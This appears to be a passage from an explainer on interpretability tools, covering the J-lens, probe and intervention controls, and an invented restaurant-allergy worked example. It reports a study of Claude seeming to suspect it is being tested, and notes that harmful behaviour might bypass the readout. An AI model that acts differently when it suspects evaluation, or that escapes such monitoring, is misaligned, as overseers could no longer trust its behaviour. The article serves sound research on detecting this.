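The result for factual questions weakens the case that Qwen uses a separate unspoken step, because changing the step may change the answer directly. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from the team's errors or a weaker model. Nanda still accepts the main claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared working memory, and expects the J-lens to help suggest explanations.

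Copying the method takes little data. The original J-lens averages over 1,000 texts, but 10 give almost the same quality, and Nanda's team used 25. They also found something new because Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that hold a whole phrase. Four tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared at ambiguous sentences. In one example picked by the team, Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but it praised the egg's nutritional value after they pushed its activations away from those four tokens. Models with mostly English vocabularies may do the same thing, but a J-lens could not show it as a single token.

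Gurnee and colleagues list limits of their work. At some positions, nobody can make sense of the top words. They don't know how content gets into the J-space, or whether the noise in the first third of the network means that nothing reportable is there or that the lens can't read it. They warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it until it became automatic. So a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using the idea.

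### Separating signal from artefact

One way to check a tool is to run it on a network that has learned nothing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Šekrst and Geld write that a method whose output stays the same after this fails to explain anything about the model.

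The same check is useful for probes. Even in a network with random weights, different words produce different activations, so a probe can often learn to identify the words. If a probe for "French text" works almost as well on the random network, its success is little evidence of what the trained model has learned. A similar control is to shuffle the labels in the probe's training examples, as Mazaheri did with the probe for the language of a passage.

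One way to test a readout is to change the input and see whether the readout changes as it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for descriptions in which Claude seemed to suspect a test. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone in a lab. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within noise. The signs were also more common in evaluations than in ordinary use. They appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

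Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way as a belief about being tested. Changing the input can show that a readout tracks some difference between two sets of texts, but the texts may differ in more than one way. The fewer differences there are, the easier it is to tell which one the readout tracks.

Interventions also need a control, such as a push of the same size in a random direction, to show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the idea. J-lens vectors are only approximate, so removing one may leave much of the idea in place, as Nanda notes. Pushing harder to compensate also increases the error.

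### Testing one claim

Suppose a restaurant uses a language model to answer messages. A guest writes that they have a nut allergy, will arrive at eight and want a dessert recommendation. The menu has almond cake and lemon tart, and the model recommends the tart. Someone claims the model is attending to the allergy. The figures below are invented, but the procedure would work on any open model.

1. **Make the claim specific.** "When the model writes the name of the dessert, it is using the guest's allergy" is a claim that can fail. The tester decides in advance which results would count against it.

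2. **Change the message.** The tester runs each version 50 times and counts how often the model recommends the tart.

| Message | Lemon tart, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No allergy | 30 |
| Allergic to nuts | 48 |
| Allergic to lemons | 2 |
| Allergic to nuts, arriving at nine instead of eight | 47 |

The allergy matters, unlike the arrival time. Without the first row, the tester might have counted the model's slight preference for tart as evidence. A user can do this step with any chatbot because it doesn't require access to activations.

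3. **Find out when the model uses the allergy.** The tester blocks attention from the position where the model names the dessert to the sentence about the allergy. Suppose the count stays at 48. The tester then also blocks attention to that sentence from all the tokens in between, and the count falls to 31, about the same as with no allergy. The model had already copied the information to later tokens. It was using the allergy when it named the dessert, but it was no longer drawing on the sentence itself, so a heatmap of that moment could have missed it.

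4. **Read the activations.** The tester applies the J-lens to the middle layers and looks for words such as "nuts" and "allergy". For comparison, the tester uses messages that mention nuts for no important reason, such as praise for the snacks at the bar, because a bare mention can be enough to make a word appear. Separate messages serve to set the cutoff for counting a word as present.

5. **Change the activations.** The tester swaps the patterns for "nuts" and "lemon" at the allergy sentence only, since the menu also mentions lemon. If the model treats the swapped-in word as the guest's allergy, it should now recommend almond cake. If the swap only makes the word "lemon" more likely, the model should still recommend lemon tart. Choosing a swap for which the two explanations predict different answers is worth the trouble, because a simple push towards a word can otherwise look like reasoning.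 As a control, the tester also swaps two unrelated words at the same strength.

6. **Compare the results.**

| Changing the message changes the answer | "Nuts" appears in the J-lens | Swapping the pattern changes the answer | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model used the allergy, and the J-lens found a form of it that the answer depends on |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model used the allergy, but perhaps in another form, or the swap was too weak |
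| Yes | No | Not tested | The model used the allergy in a form that the J-lens missed |
| No | Yes | No | The information was present, but there is no evidence that the model used it |

In the third case, the tester could train a probe for the allergy or read autoencoder descriptions at several neighbouring tokens, then test any finding with another intervention. In all four cases, the tester should repeat the procedure with other guests, allergies and menus, because a result from one message may depend on its wording.
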